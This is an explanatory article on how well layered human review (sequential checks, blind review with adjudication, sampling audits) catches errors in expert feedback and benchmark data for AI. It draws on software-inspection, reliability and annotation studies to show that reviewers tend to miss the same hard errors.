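# Do layered human review pipelines catch errors in expert feedback data?

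## What a layered review pipeline is

AI developers pay doctors, lawyers, mathematicians, programmers and other qualified people to judge answers to difficult tasks, and use the judgements to train and test their models. Experts make mistakes, so developers and their data vendors often have a second, third or fourth person check the work before anyone uses it. These layers catch some of the mistakes, but not nearly all. A further reviewer usually finds errors that the previous one left, but reviewers tend to overlook the same errors, so each added layer removes fewer than it would if reviewers missed errors independently. Auditors have found faults even in published test sets that several experts had approved.

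### Expert feedback data

Expert feedback data consists of judgements by qualified people on answers to hard tasks. The most common kind is the preference, in which an annotator reads two answers to the same request and records which is better. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a data set of more than 40,000 such comparisons. Annotators and chose from a six-step scale, from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better", and justified their choice in a sentence or two. Annotators of science questions needed a relevant degree. Developers use these comparisons to train a reward model, which learns to score answers as the annotators would, and then train the main model to earn high scores. Lambert points out in *Preference Data*, a chapter of a book on this kind of training, that the preferred answer only has to be better than the alternative, so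 an annotator who picks the less bad of two wrong answers has made no mistake.

A graded solution is an answer with a numerical score. In *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026), 48 experts with doctoral-level training scored AI-written proofs of 272 university mathematics problems from 0 to 1, where 0.25 marked a fundamental logical failure and 0.9 a sound proof with a slip in the exposition. The study then used these scores to test AI graders, so the test is only as reliable as the experts' scores. One AI grader, Llama 4 Maverick, passed 90.2 percent of the proofs, while the experts passed 67.7 percent.

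In a critique, the expert explains what is right and wrong with an answer. For *HelpSteer3* (2025), annotators wrote such feedback and a separate group rewrote the answers to follow it. The project trained one model to produce feedback and another to make the edits.

A rubric is a list of criteria, usually weighted, for scoring answers to a task. A rubric for a legal memo might award a few points for naming the right statute and more for applying it properly. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) describes how to turn a fixed amount of expert grading into a rubric that an AI grader can apply repeatedly, with the weighted total as the training reward. This saves expert time, but one badly written criterion affects every answer the grader scores. According to the paper, developers can trace a low score to a specific criterion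 and correct it, which is hard to do with an ordinary reward model.

Vendors do much of this work under commercial contracts. Lambert describes a small contract, worth about $500,000, in which the vendor delivers data in weekly batches over six weeks and the buyer expects to discard a larger share of the early batches than of the later ones.

### Tiers and arrangements

A layered review pipeline is a process in which at least one other person checks someone's work before it is used. The first annotator makes the judgements. A reviewer checks them one by one, an auditor examines work that others have already passed, and an adjudicator decides between two judgements that differ. Titles vary between companies, and one person may hold several of these roles.

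What each person gets to see matters more than the number of tiers. In **sequential verification**, the second person checks the work with the first person's verdict in view. In *Xpertbench* (2026), a test of professional tasks, at least one more expert from the same field reads each finished rubric and returns it to its writer until no issues remain. OpenAI did something similar on a larger scale for *GDPval*, its test of work from 44 occupations (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). Each of the 1,320 tasks went through at least three human reviews, and five on average, with revisions in between. Sequential verification suits long or written work because the reviewer can comment and the writer can improve, but it has the drawback that the reviewer starts from somebody else's conclusion.

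**Blind second review with adjudication** removes that starting point. Two people judge the same item without seeing each other's verdict, and a third settles any difference. Gonzalez and colleagues gave each mathematics problem to two independent experts whenever they could, with a third to adjudicate. Projects settle disagreements in different ways. In *RubricBench* (2026), a senior reviewer merges two independently written rubrics and keeps only the criteria with consensus behind them, which filters out idiosyncratic items but could also drop a good criterion that only one expert thought of. *DataSpace* (2026) is unusual in ruling out majority voting. Reviewers who disagree must identify the conflicting claim and cite the place in the task's files that bears on it. In *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild*, Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych (2023) surveyed papers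 that introduced text data sets. Where adjudication applied, 34 percent used a majority vote, 14 percent had a skilled person decide, and 46 percent did not clearly report a method. Whatever the method, adjudicators normally see only the disagreements, so an item goes through if both experts make the same mistake.

In a **sampling audit**, somebody checks a random part of the data to estimate how much of the whole is wrong. The audit corrects only the items it touches, unless a bad result leads the developer to send the batch back. The estimate also depends on how well the auditors spot errors. The makers of TACRED, a data set of labels for how people and organisations in a sentence relate to each other, inspected 300 items and estimated that about 6.7 percent were wrong. A later team inspected every item and put the figure at 23.9 percent. Klie and colleagues use this case to argue for larger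 samples and recommend at least 500 items, but sample size can hardly explain the whole gap. With 300 randomly drawn items, chance alone would leave a range of roughly 4 to 10 percent, so the first inspectors probably missed errors, or the two teams held the labels to different standards.

Real pipelines mix these arrangements. For *EHR-Bench* (2026), a Chinese test of AI for recruitment, one expert reviewed every sample and passed the unclear or difficult ones to a second, and a third resolved disagreements. The project also spot-checked 1,250 records and had 760 independently annotated twice. These extra checks matter because, in the main review, errors that the first expert made with confidence never reach the second.

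### One task's route through Harbor-Index

*Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) documents a longer pipeline in enough detail to follow a single item through it. Harbor-Index is a set of tasks for testing AI agents, which are models that use tools and work through many steps. Each task has an instruction, a working environment, a reference solution and a test of whether the agent succeeded. Reviewers judge whether all four parts are sound.

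The starting pool has 6,627 programming tasks. Three leading models make a total of 18 attempts at each task, and only the 1,311 tasks with at most six successes are kept. This filter keeps hard tasks, but it also keeps broken ones, because nobody can pass a test that rejects right answers. An AI auditor, Gemini 3 Flash, then reads each remaining task along with records of several attempts. It checks whether the test requires only what the instruction calls for, and whether the difficulty comes from real reasoning or from trivia such as an unstated file format. This leaves 307 tasks.

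Each task then went to human review. The project had 14 reviewers with experience in the relevant fields. A senior reviewer could clear a task alone, but junior reviewers had to work in groups of at least two. Reviewers could accept a task, flag it for repair, reject it or escalate it. More than 110 tasks passed, and a panel of three senior reviewers chose 100 of them for quality, difficulty, variety and insight.

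At least two senior reviewers then went back through all 100 tasks, checking the records of what the agents had done for correct solutions that had failed the test and wrong ones that had passed. They repaired what they could, reran the models, and dropped tasks that stayed broken or had become too easy, which left 82 in the published set.

This second audit found defects in tasks that had already passed an AI auditor, one or two human reviewers and a panel. The 18 dropped tasks do not amount to an 18 percent miss rate, because some were dropped after a repair made them easy, and other faulty tasks were fixed and kept. Shi and colleagues report the minimum number of people who reviewed each task, but not how often the human reviewers agreed, because the review method changed during the project. The protocol also does not specify whether the second junior reviewer saw the first one's verdict.

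### Counting what a reviewer catches

Calculating a miss rate requires knowing how many errors were present before the review, which Harbor-Index could not provide. Suppose we know that a batch of 1,000 graded answers contains 100 with the wrong grade, and one reviewer checks every answer.

| | Reviewer marks it wrong | Reviewer passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade is wrong | 60 | 40 | 100 |
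| Grade is correct | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 105 | 895 | 1,000 |

The detection rate is the share of errors that the reviewer finds, here 60 of 100, or 60 percent. The miss rate is the share the reviewer misses, here 40 percent. A false alarm is a correct item that the reviewer marks as wrong, and there are 45 of them, or 5 percent of the correct grades. Residual error is the share of items still wrong after the last layer of review.

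Residual error depends on what happens to the marked items. If an adjudicator decides all 105 correctly, only the 40 wrong grades the reviewer missed remain, and residual error falls from 10 percent to 4 percent. If the reviewer overrules the first grader on a pass-or-fail question, the 45 false alarms become new errors, so 85 grades are wrong and residual error falls only to 8.5 percent. When most of the incoming work is correct, even a fairly low rate of false alarms can offset much of the gain from review.

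### Agreement and accuracy

Filling in such a table requires knowing the right answer for every item. Hard tasks seldom have an answer key, which is why developers hire experts, and any reference answer comes from an expert who may be wrong. Some requests, such as one for an engaging story, may have no single right judgement. Researchers can instead plant known mistakes, called seeded errors, and count how many the reviewers catch, but this takes extra work and only measures how well reviewers find the kind of mistake planted.

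Experts also disagree more on the most important judgements, such as whether an answer's reasoning is sound. For *IMProofBench* (2025), a test of research-level mathematics, several people independently graded answers to 18 questions. Two graders gave the same mark for overall progress, scored from 0 to 3, in 56.2 percent of comparisons. They agreed 93.7 percent of the time on whether the final answer was correct, but only 66.7 percent of the time on whether the answer contained incorrect logic. The project's regular graders knew their own questions better than these graders did, so the project's actual grades may be more consistent. In GDPval, where experts compared finished pieces of professional work, they agreed 71 percent of the time.

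Without an answer key, most projects that report any measure of quality report agreement between annotators. Of the papers with human annotators that Klie and colleagues examined, 52 percent gave an agreement figure and 18 percent an estimated error rate. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) used an AI model to extract the details of 2,667 annotation tasks from language-technology papers published between 2018 and 2025. The papers usually stated how they had recruited annotators, but often left out agreement values and how they had handled disagreement, especially when the purpose of the annotation was to evaluate a model. An omission does not prove that a project skipped the step, as Kunilovskaya and colleagues stress, but readers cannot tell whether it did.

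The usual statistic is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, gives the formula as κ = (P<sub>o</sub> − P<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − P<sub>e</sub>), where P<sub>o</sub> is the share of items on which two annotators agree and P<sub>e</sub> is the share on which they would agree by chance. For example, two mathematicians might each mark the same 100 proofs as valid or invalid. If they accept the same 50, reject the same 40, and split on the other 10, with each accepting five, P<sub>o</sub> is 0.90. Each accepts 55 percent of the proofs, so P<sub>e</sub> is 0.55² + 0.45², or 0.505, and kappa is 0.80, which many guides would label substantial or better.

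Now suppose 20 of the 50 proofs they both accepted rest on a false step that both learned as true. Kappa is still 0.80 because the formula doesn't account for whether the verdicts are correct. At least a fifth of the verdicts are wrong, and no adjudicator will see those 20 proofs because nobody disagreed about them. Klie and colleagues make the general point that, where a right label exists, agreement is necessary but not sufficient for good labels.

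In *How Are Citations Wrong?* (2026), two annotators labelled errors in scientific citations, and an expert then checked the labels they had agreed on. The expert confirmed all of these labels in one part of the data and 83.3 percent in the other. The second figure shows that agreed labels can be wrong, but it comes from a sample of only 15 citations, so it is a poor estimate of how often this happens.

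Some agreement figures are also high partly because of how a project filters its data. Wang and colleagues report a weighted kappa of 0.89 for HelpSteer3-Preference. They collected three to five judgements per item, kept the three closest to one another, and discarded items where even those three were far apart. They give this filtering as one reason for the high figure. It removes careless judgements, but it would also remove the judgement of a lone annotator who noticed something the others had missed.

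### Why compare it with software inspection

Few AI developers publish detection rates for their reviewers, so part of the evidence has to come from other fields. The closest large body of evidence is on code inspection, in which a team of programmers reads code in formal stages to find defects. Companies have measured this since the 1970s. Code inspection resembles expert review of AI answers in the ways that matter, since trained people read long, difficult, mostly correct material by a competent colleague, and the faults are easy to miss. Unlike errors in feedback data, software defects that inspectors miss tend to turn up later, in testing or in use, so a company can add them to the defects the inspectors found and calculate a detection rate.

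The comparison with code is weakest here. Running a program can show that it has a fault, for example when it crashes, but a preference between two essays or a grade for a treatment plan can't be tested this way. A wrong preference makes the reward model slightly less accurate, and the developer may never trace the effect back to the item that caused it.

Running a task's tests doesn't always show whether the task is sound, though. One task that Shi and colleagues rejected had an official answer based on a faulty distance formula, so its test penalised agents who had corrected the formula. Another asked for a program to be translated into Rust, and its tests failed correct translations whose interface differed from a handwritten original. An expert had to read those tests to find that they were wrong. Inspection figures are probably a fair guide to what reviewers can do on tasks of this sort.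 They are a poorer guide for preferences and open-ended grades, where two competent experts may disagree about whether there is a fault.

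## The probability of an error surviving several reviews

A detection rate describes one reviewer or one layer. The combined effect of several layers also depends on how much the reviewers miss the same errors. Suppose a batch of 1,000 graded answers contains 200 wrong grades, and every reviewer misses 40 percent of the errors. Experiments have found both higher and lower miss rates. For simplicity, suppose also that reviewers never object to a correct grade and that someone properly fixes every error they find.

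If the misses are independent, the second reviewer is equally likely to miss an error whether or not the first missed it, so the miss rates multiply. One layer of review leaves 80 errors, two leave 32 and three leave about 13.

Errors are rarely equally hard to see, though. A mathematician checking a proof will notice a wrong sum more often than a theorem applied where its conditions don't hold. Suppose 100 of the 200 errors are easy and reviewers miss 10 percent of them, while the other 100 are hard and reviewers miss 70 percent. The average miss rate is still 40 percent.

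| Layers of review | Errors left if misses are independent | Errors left if half are easy and half hard |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 200 |
| 1 | 80 | 80 |
| 2 | 32 | 50 |
| 3 | 13 | 34 |
| 4 | 5 | 24 |

After one layer, 80 errors survive in both cases, but in the second case 10 of them are easy and 70 are hard. The next reviewer, who would find 60 percent of the errors in a fresh batch, finds only 30 of these 80, or 37.5 percent. The third reviewer finds 31 percent of what is left. The reviewers' misses correlate only because some errors are harder to find than others, since the reviewers never saw each other's verdicts and none of them was less careful than the one before.

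### The Eckhardt-Lee result

The general rule comes from software engineering. Engineers make hardware reliable by installing several copies of a component, and some hoped to do the same with software by having separate teams write the same program and taking a vote among the programs' outputs. In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) modeled how often such programs would fail on the same input. Their model applies to review if each reviewer is treated as a program and each error as an input on which programs may fail.

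For any particular error, let θ be the share of reviewers in the available pool who would miss it. If a manager picks two reviewers at random and they work separately, both miss that error with probability θ². The probability that both miss a randomly chosen error is therefore the average of θ² over all errors. The average of a squared quantity equals the square of its average plus its variance, so:

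P(both miss) = (mean miss rate)² + variance of the miss rate across errors

In the example, the mean is 0.4. The easy errors lie 0.3 below it and the hard ones 0.3 above it, so the variance is 0.3², or 0.09. Adding the square of the mean, 0.16, gives 0.25, and a quarter of 200 errors is 50, as in the table.

Because the variance in miss rates across errors cannot be negative, two reviewers from the same pool can do no better than if they missed errors independently. Eckhardt and Lee prove that independence holds only when every error has the same miss rate, a condition they consider unlikely in most applications. They illustrate this with two coins that each show tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another. If the conditions are equally likely, each coin shows tails half the time, but both show tails 26 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent if they were independent.

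That gap is tiny, but it can become enormous when failures are rare. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's numerical examples, a single program fails on about 2 inputs in 10,000. If failures were independent, a majority vote among five programs would cut them by more than five orders of magnitude. With the spread of difficulty that Eckhardt and Lee assumed, it cuts them by about two orders, and getting below one failure in a billion takes 17 programs instead of five. They invented that spread because nobody had measured it. Similarly, if excellent reviewers miss only 1 percent of errors, but all miss the same 1 percent, ten layers of review leave as many errors as one.

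When the reviewers come from different pools, a covariance replaces the variance in the formula. It measures whether errors that are hard for one group are also hard for the other, and it can be negative. Suppose a clinician misses 10 percent of the medical errors in a set of answers and 70 percent of the statistical ones, while a statistician has the opposite rates. With 100 errors of each kind, the two together miss 7 percent of each, or 14 errors in total. If each instead missed 40 percent of all errors independently, 32 would remain. Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, show that results of this kind apply to methods of finding faults as well as to separately written programs. A developer gains from this only if the second expert has different weak spots, and two cardiologists with the same training are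 closer to two draws from one pool.

### A test with 27 programs

Knight and Leveson tested the independence assumption directly in their 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Working from the same specification, 27 students at two American universities each wrote a program to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students were told not to discuss the work, and each program had to pass 200 randomly generated tests. Knight and Leveson then ran a million further tests on every program and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference version.

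Six of the 27 programs never failed, and the worst failed on less than 1 percent of the cases. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 cases, about ten times the roughly 127 expected from their individual failure rates if failures were independent. On two cases, eight programs failed together. The test statistic was 100.5, and 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99 percent level.

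About half of the 45 faults involved more than one program, and the shared ones tended to be obscure. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which works in exact arithmetic but goes wrong in borderline cases when a computer rounds. More than one programmer, checking whether three points lay on a straight line, forgot one of the two angles at which they do. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may simply be harder for everybody. They also suggest that compilers and tests may remove isolated mistakes and leave the common misconceptions, just as a first layer of review leaves mostly hard errors.

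The programmers' different backgrounds did little to prevent shared faults. The shared faults that Knight and Leveson examined all involved programs from both universities, and the program by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with others. Recruiting reviewers from different institutions may therefore not make their misses independent.

The experiment used one problem, short programs and mostly inexperienced programmers, and Knight and Leveson were careful not to generalise their result to other applications. Supporters of multi-version programming still criticised it, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. *Modelling software design diversity*, a later review by Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, concluded that separately written versions clearly improve reliability somewhat, but that there was no agreement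 on how much. The main limitation for expert feedback is that the students wrote programs rather than checking them. The experiment is good evidence that capable people working separately make the same mistakes on hard material, but it did not measure how strongly reviewers' misses correlate.

### When the second checker sees the first verdict

The calculations so far assume blind second review. In sequential verification, the second reviewer may check an item less carefully because a colleague has already passed it. Nuclear safety analysts need to estimate this effect because many power plant procedures rely on one person checking another. Swain and Guttmann's *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications* (1983) gives five formulas, one for each level of dependence between two people or two actions. In the formulas, k is the probability that the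 second person would fail if the first had no influence. The table applies them to the 80 errors left by the first reviewer, with k at 0.4 and all errors equally hard.

| Dependence | Chance that the second fails if the first has failed | Value at k = 0.4 | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | k | 0.40 | 32 |
| Low | (1 + 19k) / 20 | 0.43 | 34 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6k) / 7 | 0.49 | 39 |
| High | (1 + k) / 2 | 0.70 | 56 |
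| Complete | 1 | 1.00 | 80 |

Yang and Park (2026) point out in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* that all five are versions of a single formula, a + (1 − a)k. The weight a is 0 at zero dependence, 1/20, 1/7 and 1/2 at the three levels in between, and 1 at complete dependence. One can think of a as the chance that the second checker simply goes along with the first.

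Dependence between checkers multiplies the rate of missed errors most when the checkers are good. If two people each miss 1 percent of errors independently, 1 error in 10,000 gets past both. At high dependence, the second person misses 50.5 percent of the errors the first missed, so about 1 in 200 gets past both.

According to Yang and Park, Swain and Guttmann gave no documented basis for these weights and recommended revising them once data became available, but analysts have kept using them unchanged for over four decades. The evidence for the values of *k* is also thin. Bell and Swain (1983), in *A Procedure for Conducting a Human Reliability Analysis for Nuclear Power Plants*, acknowledge that most of the handbook's error probabilities are extrapolations from similar tasks outside nuclear plants. Yang and Park have begun to estimate the weights from records of students operating a simulated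 reactor. For eight pairs of actions, their estimates of *a* range from 20 to 100 percent, but each is based on 12 to 16 trials and only one or two cases in which both actions failed. Each pair also consisted of successive steps by one operator, so the estimates provide little evidence about a colleague's check. The formulas can show what a given amount of influence would do, but measuring the actual amount requires experiments on how a first verdict affects a second.

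Influence between reviewers adds to the effect of differences in difficulty. In the example with easy and hard errors, two blind reviewers leave 50 errors. If the second reviewer has high dependence on the first, 65 survive, so the second review removes only 15 of the 80 that reached it. The two causes are also easy to confuse in a company's records. The blind reviewers behave as if a were 37.5 percent, between moderate and high dependence, although neither has influenced the other.

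### Adjudication

Adjudication differs from stacked review because the majority decides the verdict on each item. Suppose two people grade 1,000 yes-or-no items without seeing each other's verdicts, and a third person settles the disagreements. Each of the three is wrong on 20 percent of items. The final verdict is wrong whenever at least two of them are wrong. If their errors are independent, the probability of this is 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³, or 10.4 percent, roughly half the error rate of a single grader.

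Now suppose that each person is wrong 80 percent of the time on the hardest fifth of items and 5 percent of the time on the rest. The average error rate is again 20 percent, but the final verdict is wrong on 18.5 percent of items.

| Out of 1,000 items | Errors independent | Errors concentrated on a hard fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Both graders right | 640 | 730 |
| Graders disagree | 320 | 140 |
| Adjudicator decides these wrongly | 64 | 55 |
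| Both graders wrong | 40 | 130 |
| Final verdicts wrong | 104 | 185 |

Most of the surviving errors are in the 130 items that both graders get wrong. Even a perfect adjudicator would correct none of these. The graders also agree more often in the second case, on 86 percent of items compared with 68 percent in the first, so a project that reported only agreement would make the worse data set look better.

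Adjudication makes things worse on the hard items. One grader gets 160 of the 200 wrong, and the three-person procedure gets 179 wrong, because a majority vote amplifies whatever most people believe. Adding more voting graders raises the overall error rate slightly, to 18.9 percent with five, and it approaches the single grader's rate of 20 percent with a very large panel. Eckhardt and Lee found the same behaviour in their model of voting programs. In one of their examples, the failure rate is lowest with seven versions and rises with more.

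An error like this occurs only when most qualified people would give the same wrong answer to a question. That may be uncommon in routine grading, but developers deliberately collect hard items, and it is likely to happen with a plausible but wrong proof. When an error can be demonstrated once someone notices it, developers may do better to reopen the item after a single well-argued objection than to count votes.

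### Sampling audits

Auditors have the same difficulty with hard errors, so their audits understate the error rate. In the earlier example of 1,000 graded answers with 100 easy and 100 hard errors, 10 easy and 70 hard errors remain after one layer of review, so 8 percent of the items are wrong. If an auditor with the same abilities as the reviewer checked every item, they would find 9 of the easy errors and 21 of the hard ones, and would report an error rate of 3 percent. A buyer who accepts batches with up to 5 percent errors would accept this one based on the audit.

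A random sample gives the same result on average, with some noise. If the auditor checks 500 items, the reported rate will usually fall between 1.5 and 4.5 percent. A larger sample narrows that range, but the range stays centered near 3 percent rather than 8. Klie and colleagues' advice to inspect at least 500 items therefore addresses only sampling noise, which is one of the two sources of error in an audit.

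Correcting for the auditor's known detection rate only partly fixes the underestimate. A developer who knows that auditors find 60 percent of errors in fresh work could divide 3 percent by 0.6 and get 5 percent. The true rate is 8 percent, because the auditor finds only 37.5 percent of the errors that a previous reviewer missed. The gap grows relative to the true rate with each layer. After two layers, 5 percent of the items are wrong and the auditor reports 1.6 percent.

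False alarms raise the reported error rate. If the auditor also wrongly flags 5 percent of the 920 correct items, those 46 false alarms join the 30 real errors and bring the reported rate to 7.6 percent. This is close to the true rate of 8 percent only by coincidence, and most of the items the auditor flagged are correct. An audit's error rate is more reliable if someone has confirmed the reported errors and if the auditors had something the reviewers lacked, such as more time, a different specialism or a way to check the answer independently.

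### Estimating the errors that nobody found

Ecologists face a similar problem when they count animals they cannot all catch. In capture-recapture estimation, they catch some animals, mark and release them, and later catch a second group. If half of the second group carry marks, the first catch probably took about half of the population. According to *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*, the method entered software inspection in 1992, with reviewers in place of trapping days and defects in place of animals. The simplest version is:

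estimated total = (errors found by A × errors found by B) / errors found by both

The formula underestimates the total in the running example of 200 errors. Each reviewer finds 120 errors, 90 easy and 30 hard. Both reviewers find 90 of the same errors, 81 easy and 9 hard, so the formula gives a total of 120 × 120 / 90, or 160. Together they have found 150 different errors, so the developer concludes that about 10 remain, when the true number is 50.

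The formula goes wrong because it overestimates B's detection rate. B found 90 of A's 120 errors, which suggests a rate of 75 percent, but most of those 120 were easy errors that B is also good at finding. B's rate over all 200 errors is 60 percent. If A and B had missed errors independently, they would have found 72 in common, and the formula would have given exactly 200. The variance in difficulty that helps errors survive several reviews in the Eckhardt-Lee result also makes this formula underestimate the total.

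El Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating Capture-Recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, simulated the effect on documents containing 30 defects. In one set of runs, two equally able inspectors each had a 72 percent chance of finding an easy defect and an 8 percent chance of finding a difficult one. The typical estimate was 3 percent too low when all the defects were easy, 30 percent too low when a third were difficult, and 57 percent too low when two thirds were.

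Tests on real documents gave similar results. In *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections*, Briand, El Emam and colleagues (1997) had software professionals at NASA inspect requirements documents whose defects were already known. The estimates were generally too low, and none of the methods was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors. With four or five, a method that allows some defects to be harder to find than others was typically off by 5 to 16 percent. Most feedback projects assign only two or three people to an item, and Briand and colleagues advise against using these estimates with so few.

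An estimate that is too low can still lead to the right decision. El Emam and Laitenberger give the example of a company that wants inspections to find at least 57 percent of defects. If inspectors have found 20 of 30 defects and the estimated total is 24, the company correctly lets the document through. In their simulations, Chapman's corrected form of the simple formula led to better decisions than the usual practice of never inspecting a document twice. A developer could reasonably use capture-recapture to pick out the worst batches, but should be suspicious of an estimate that few errors remain. The reviewers also have to work without seeing each other's findings. If B has seen A's list, the overlap grows and the estimated total falls further. False alarms left in the lists usually raise the estimate, because the two reviewers will seldom report the same ones.

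Seeded errors avoid the problem with overlap because the share a reviewer finds directly estimates the detection rate. Briand and colleagues trace the idea in software to a 1972 report by Mills. Suppose a program has 200 real errors and a developer plants 50 more with the same mix of easy and hard ones. A reviewer finds 30 planted errors and 120 real ones, so the estimated number of real errors is 120 / 0.6 = 200, which is correct. This method needs only one reviewer, and variation in difficulty doesn't bias the estimate as long as the planted errors are, on average, as hard to find as the real ones.

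It is difficult to plant errors that are as hard to find as natural ones. According to Briand and colleagues, Musa and colleagues argued that planted defects are much easier to find. If all 50 planted errors resembled the easy half, the reviewer would find 45 of them, and the developer would estimate 133 errors instead of 200. The estimate is also imprecise when few errors are planted. Finding 30 of 50 is compatible with a detection rate of about 46 to 74 percent, and so with a total of about 160 to 260 errors.

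A developer can also plant only mistakes that somebody has recognised, so the planted errors will not include a misconception shared by the whole profession. Errors from past batches that were discovered late, for example when a user complained or a proof checker rejected a step, are probably better to plant than invented ones because they have already got past at least one reviewer.

### When another layer does harm

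The examples of stacked review left out false alarms. If the reviewer's verdict simply replaces the earlier one, an extra layer reduces errors only when it repairs more items than it spoils:

error rate × detection rate > (1 − error rate) × false-alarm rate

As the data improve, a review repairs fewer errors and spoils slightly more correct items. Suppose 80 of 1,000 items are wrong and the next reviewer wrongly changes 5 percent of the correct ones. If the reviewer still finds 60 percent of the errors, the review repairs 48 items and spoils 46, improving the batch by only two items. If the errors are mostly hard ones that a first review missed, the reviewer repairs only 30 and still spoils 46, which raises the number of wrong items from 80 to 96. At this lower detection rate, another review helps only when more than about 12 percent of the incoming items are wrong.

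Adjudicating the objections limits the damage from false alarms, even if the adjudicator is no more skilled than the reviewer. In the last example, the reviewer raises 76 objections, of which 30 are justified. An adjudicator who rules on them independently upholds about 14 of the justified objections and two of the false alarms, which reduces the number of wrong items from 80 to about 68. The gain would be smaller if the reviewer and adjudicator tend to mistake the same correct items for errors. Even without that complication, the adjudicator rejects more than half of the justified objections.

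## Experiments on how many errors reviewers find

In experiments where researchers knew the errors in advance, a single reviewer found from about a fifth to three quarters of them, depending mostly on the material. Adding a second or third reviewer usually helped, but less than it would have if reviewers missed errors independently of each other.

### One reviewer

Basili and Selby (1985), in *Comparing the Effectiveness of Software Testing Strategies*, tested whether programmers find more faults by reading code or by running it. They recruited 32 professionals from NASA and the contractor Computer Sciences Corporation, with ten years' experience on average, and 42 university students. The four programs contained 34 faults, more than half of which the original programmers had made by accident. Everyone worked on three programs and used a different method on each. Code readers worked out what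 each part of the program did and compared that with the specification. Functional testers chose inputs from the specification, while structural testers chose inputs that would run every statement in the code. Both then checked the output.

The professionals found half of the faults on average. Reading found 16 percentage points more than the average of the two testing methods, so readers found roughly 60 percent. The two student groups found 55 and 40 percent overall, and reading had no clear lead over functional testing in either.

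The share of faults found depended more on the program than on the method. The professionals found 75 percent of the faults in a set of list-handling routines, 47 percent in a text formatter and 28 percent in a database program. The database program was more than twice as long as the list routines. Both contained only natural faults, so the gap between them did not come from mixing natural and planted faults.

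Some kinds of fault were also much harder to find than others. Code readers found about 70 percent of the faults in calculations but only about 20 percent of those in the use of data structures. A misspelt word in one program's error message was caught in only about one attempt in nine. This variation in difficulty makes different reviewers miss the same errors.

Testers also missed faults when they ran the program. They had the specification to compare with the output, but they reported only 70 percent of the faults that their inputs had made visible there. An AI developer who gives reviewers a tool for checking answers should expect them to miss some of the errors it reveals.

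The professionals believed they had found 75 percent of the faults when they had found 50. Code readers judged their own results best, with a correlation of 0.79 between estimated and actual shares, while functional testers' estimates had no relationship to their results. A reviewer's confidence may therefore help a developer rank reviews by thoroughness, but the stated percentage isn't a reliable measure of the share of faults found.

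Experience helped a little. The most expert professionals, with 15 years' experience on average, found 5.0 faults per program, and the junior ones, with eight years, found 3.9. Across all participants, the correlation between years of experience and faults found was only 0.22. In a study of security review, researchers hired 30 web developers to look for seven known vulnerabilities in a small application. None of them found all seven, and more experienced developers were not necessarily more accurate. Developers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones, so some of their apparent skill may have been a greater willingness to report problems.

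Experiments with spreadsheets give similar results. *Sarbanes-Oxley* (Panko and Ordway, 2008), a paper on errors in corporate accounts, collects experiments on people checking material alone. Myers found that reviewers caught a third of the faults in one program, and Johnson and Tjahjono found that reviewers caught 22 percent of those in another. In two studies by Galletta and colleagues, participants found 51 and 66 percent of the errors planted in a spreadsheet. Panko's participants found 63 percent, and did much worse on long formulas than on short ones.

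Panko and Ordway also describe an experiment in which Daneman and Stainton asked people to proofread text that they or somebody else had written. Twenty minutes after writing, people found 59 percent of their own word errors and 76 percent of other people's. Two weeks later, they found 83 percent of their own and 68 percent of other people's. Outsiders did better only while the text was fresh in the writer's mind. According to Panko and Ordway, nobody seems to have tested this on code or spreadsheets. The result still suggests that an expert who returns to a rubric after a break could be a useful extra reviewer.

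### Adding reviewers

Panko also had groups of three inspect the spreadsheet, and they found 83 percent of the errors. Three people who each found 63 percent and missed errors independently would together find 95 percent. Johnson and Tjahjono's groups of three found about 44 percent, roughly double the individual rate. They would have found 53 percent if their members had missed errors independently.

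Panko and Ordway stress that the groups' gain came in the errors that individuals were least likely to find. People reading separately would produce the same pattern, so it need not reflect a special strength of groups. In the earlier example with 100 easy and 100 hard errors, going from one reviewer to three removes 10 more easy errors and 36 more hard ones, because the first reviewer leaves so few easy ones.

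These results also allow a rough estimate of how many more errors further reviewers would find. The table assumes that errors range smoothly from easy to hard to find, following a beta distribution, a standard curve for quantities between 0 and 1. The rates for one and three people are measured, and the other rows are projections from a curve fitted to those two rates.

| People | Panko's spreadsheet | If misses were independent | Johnson and Tjahjono's program | If misses were independent |
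|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (measured) | 63% | 63% | 22% | 22% |
| 2 | 77% | 86% | 35% | 39% |
| 3 (measured) | 83% | 95% | 44% | 53% |
| 4 | 86% | 98% | 50% | 63% |
| 6 | 90% | over 99% | 59% | 77% |
| 9 | 93% | over 99% | 67% | 89% |

On the spreadsheet, the second person adds 14 percentage points, the third adds 6 and the ninth adds less than 1. The gains shrink more slowly on the program, where each person finds a smaller share of the faults, but nine people would still miss a third of them. The bottom rows depend heavily on the choice of curve. Working together may also have helped or hurt the groups, which the calculation doesn't account for.

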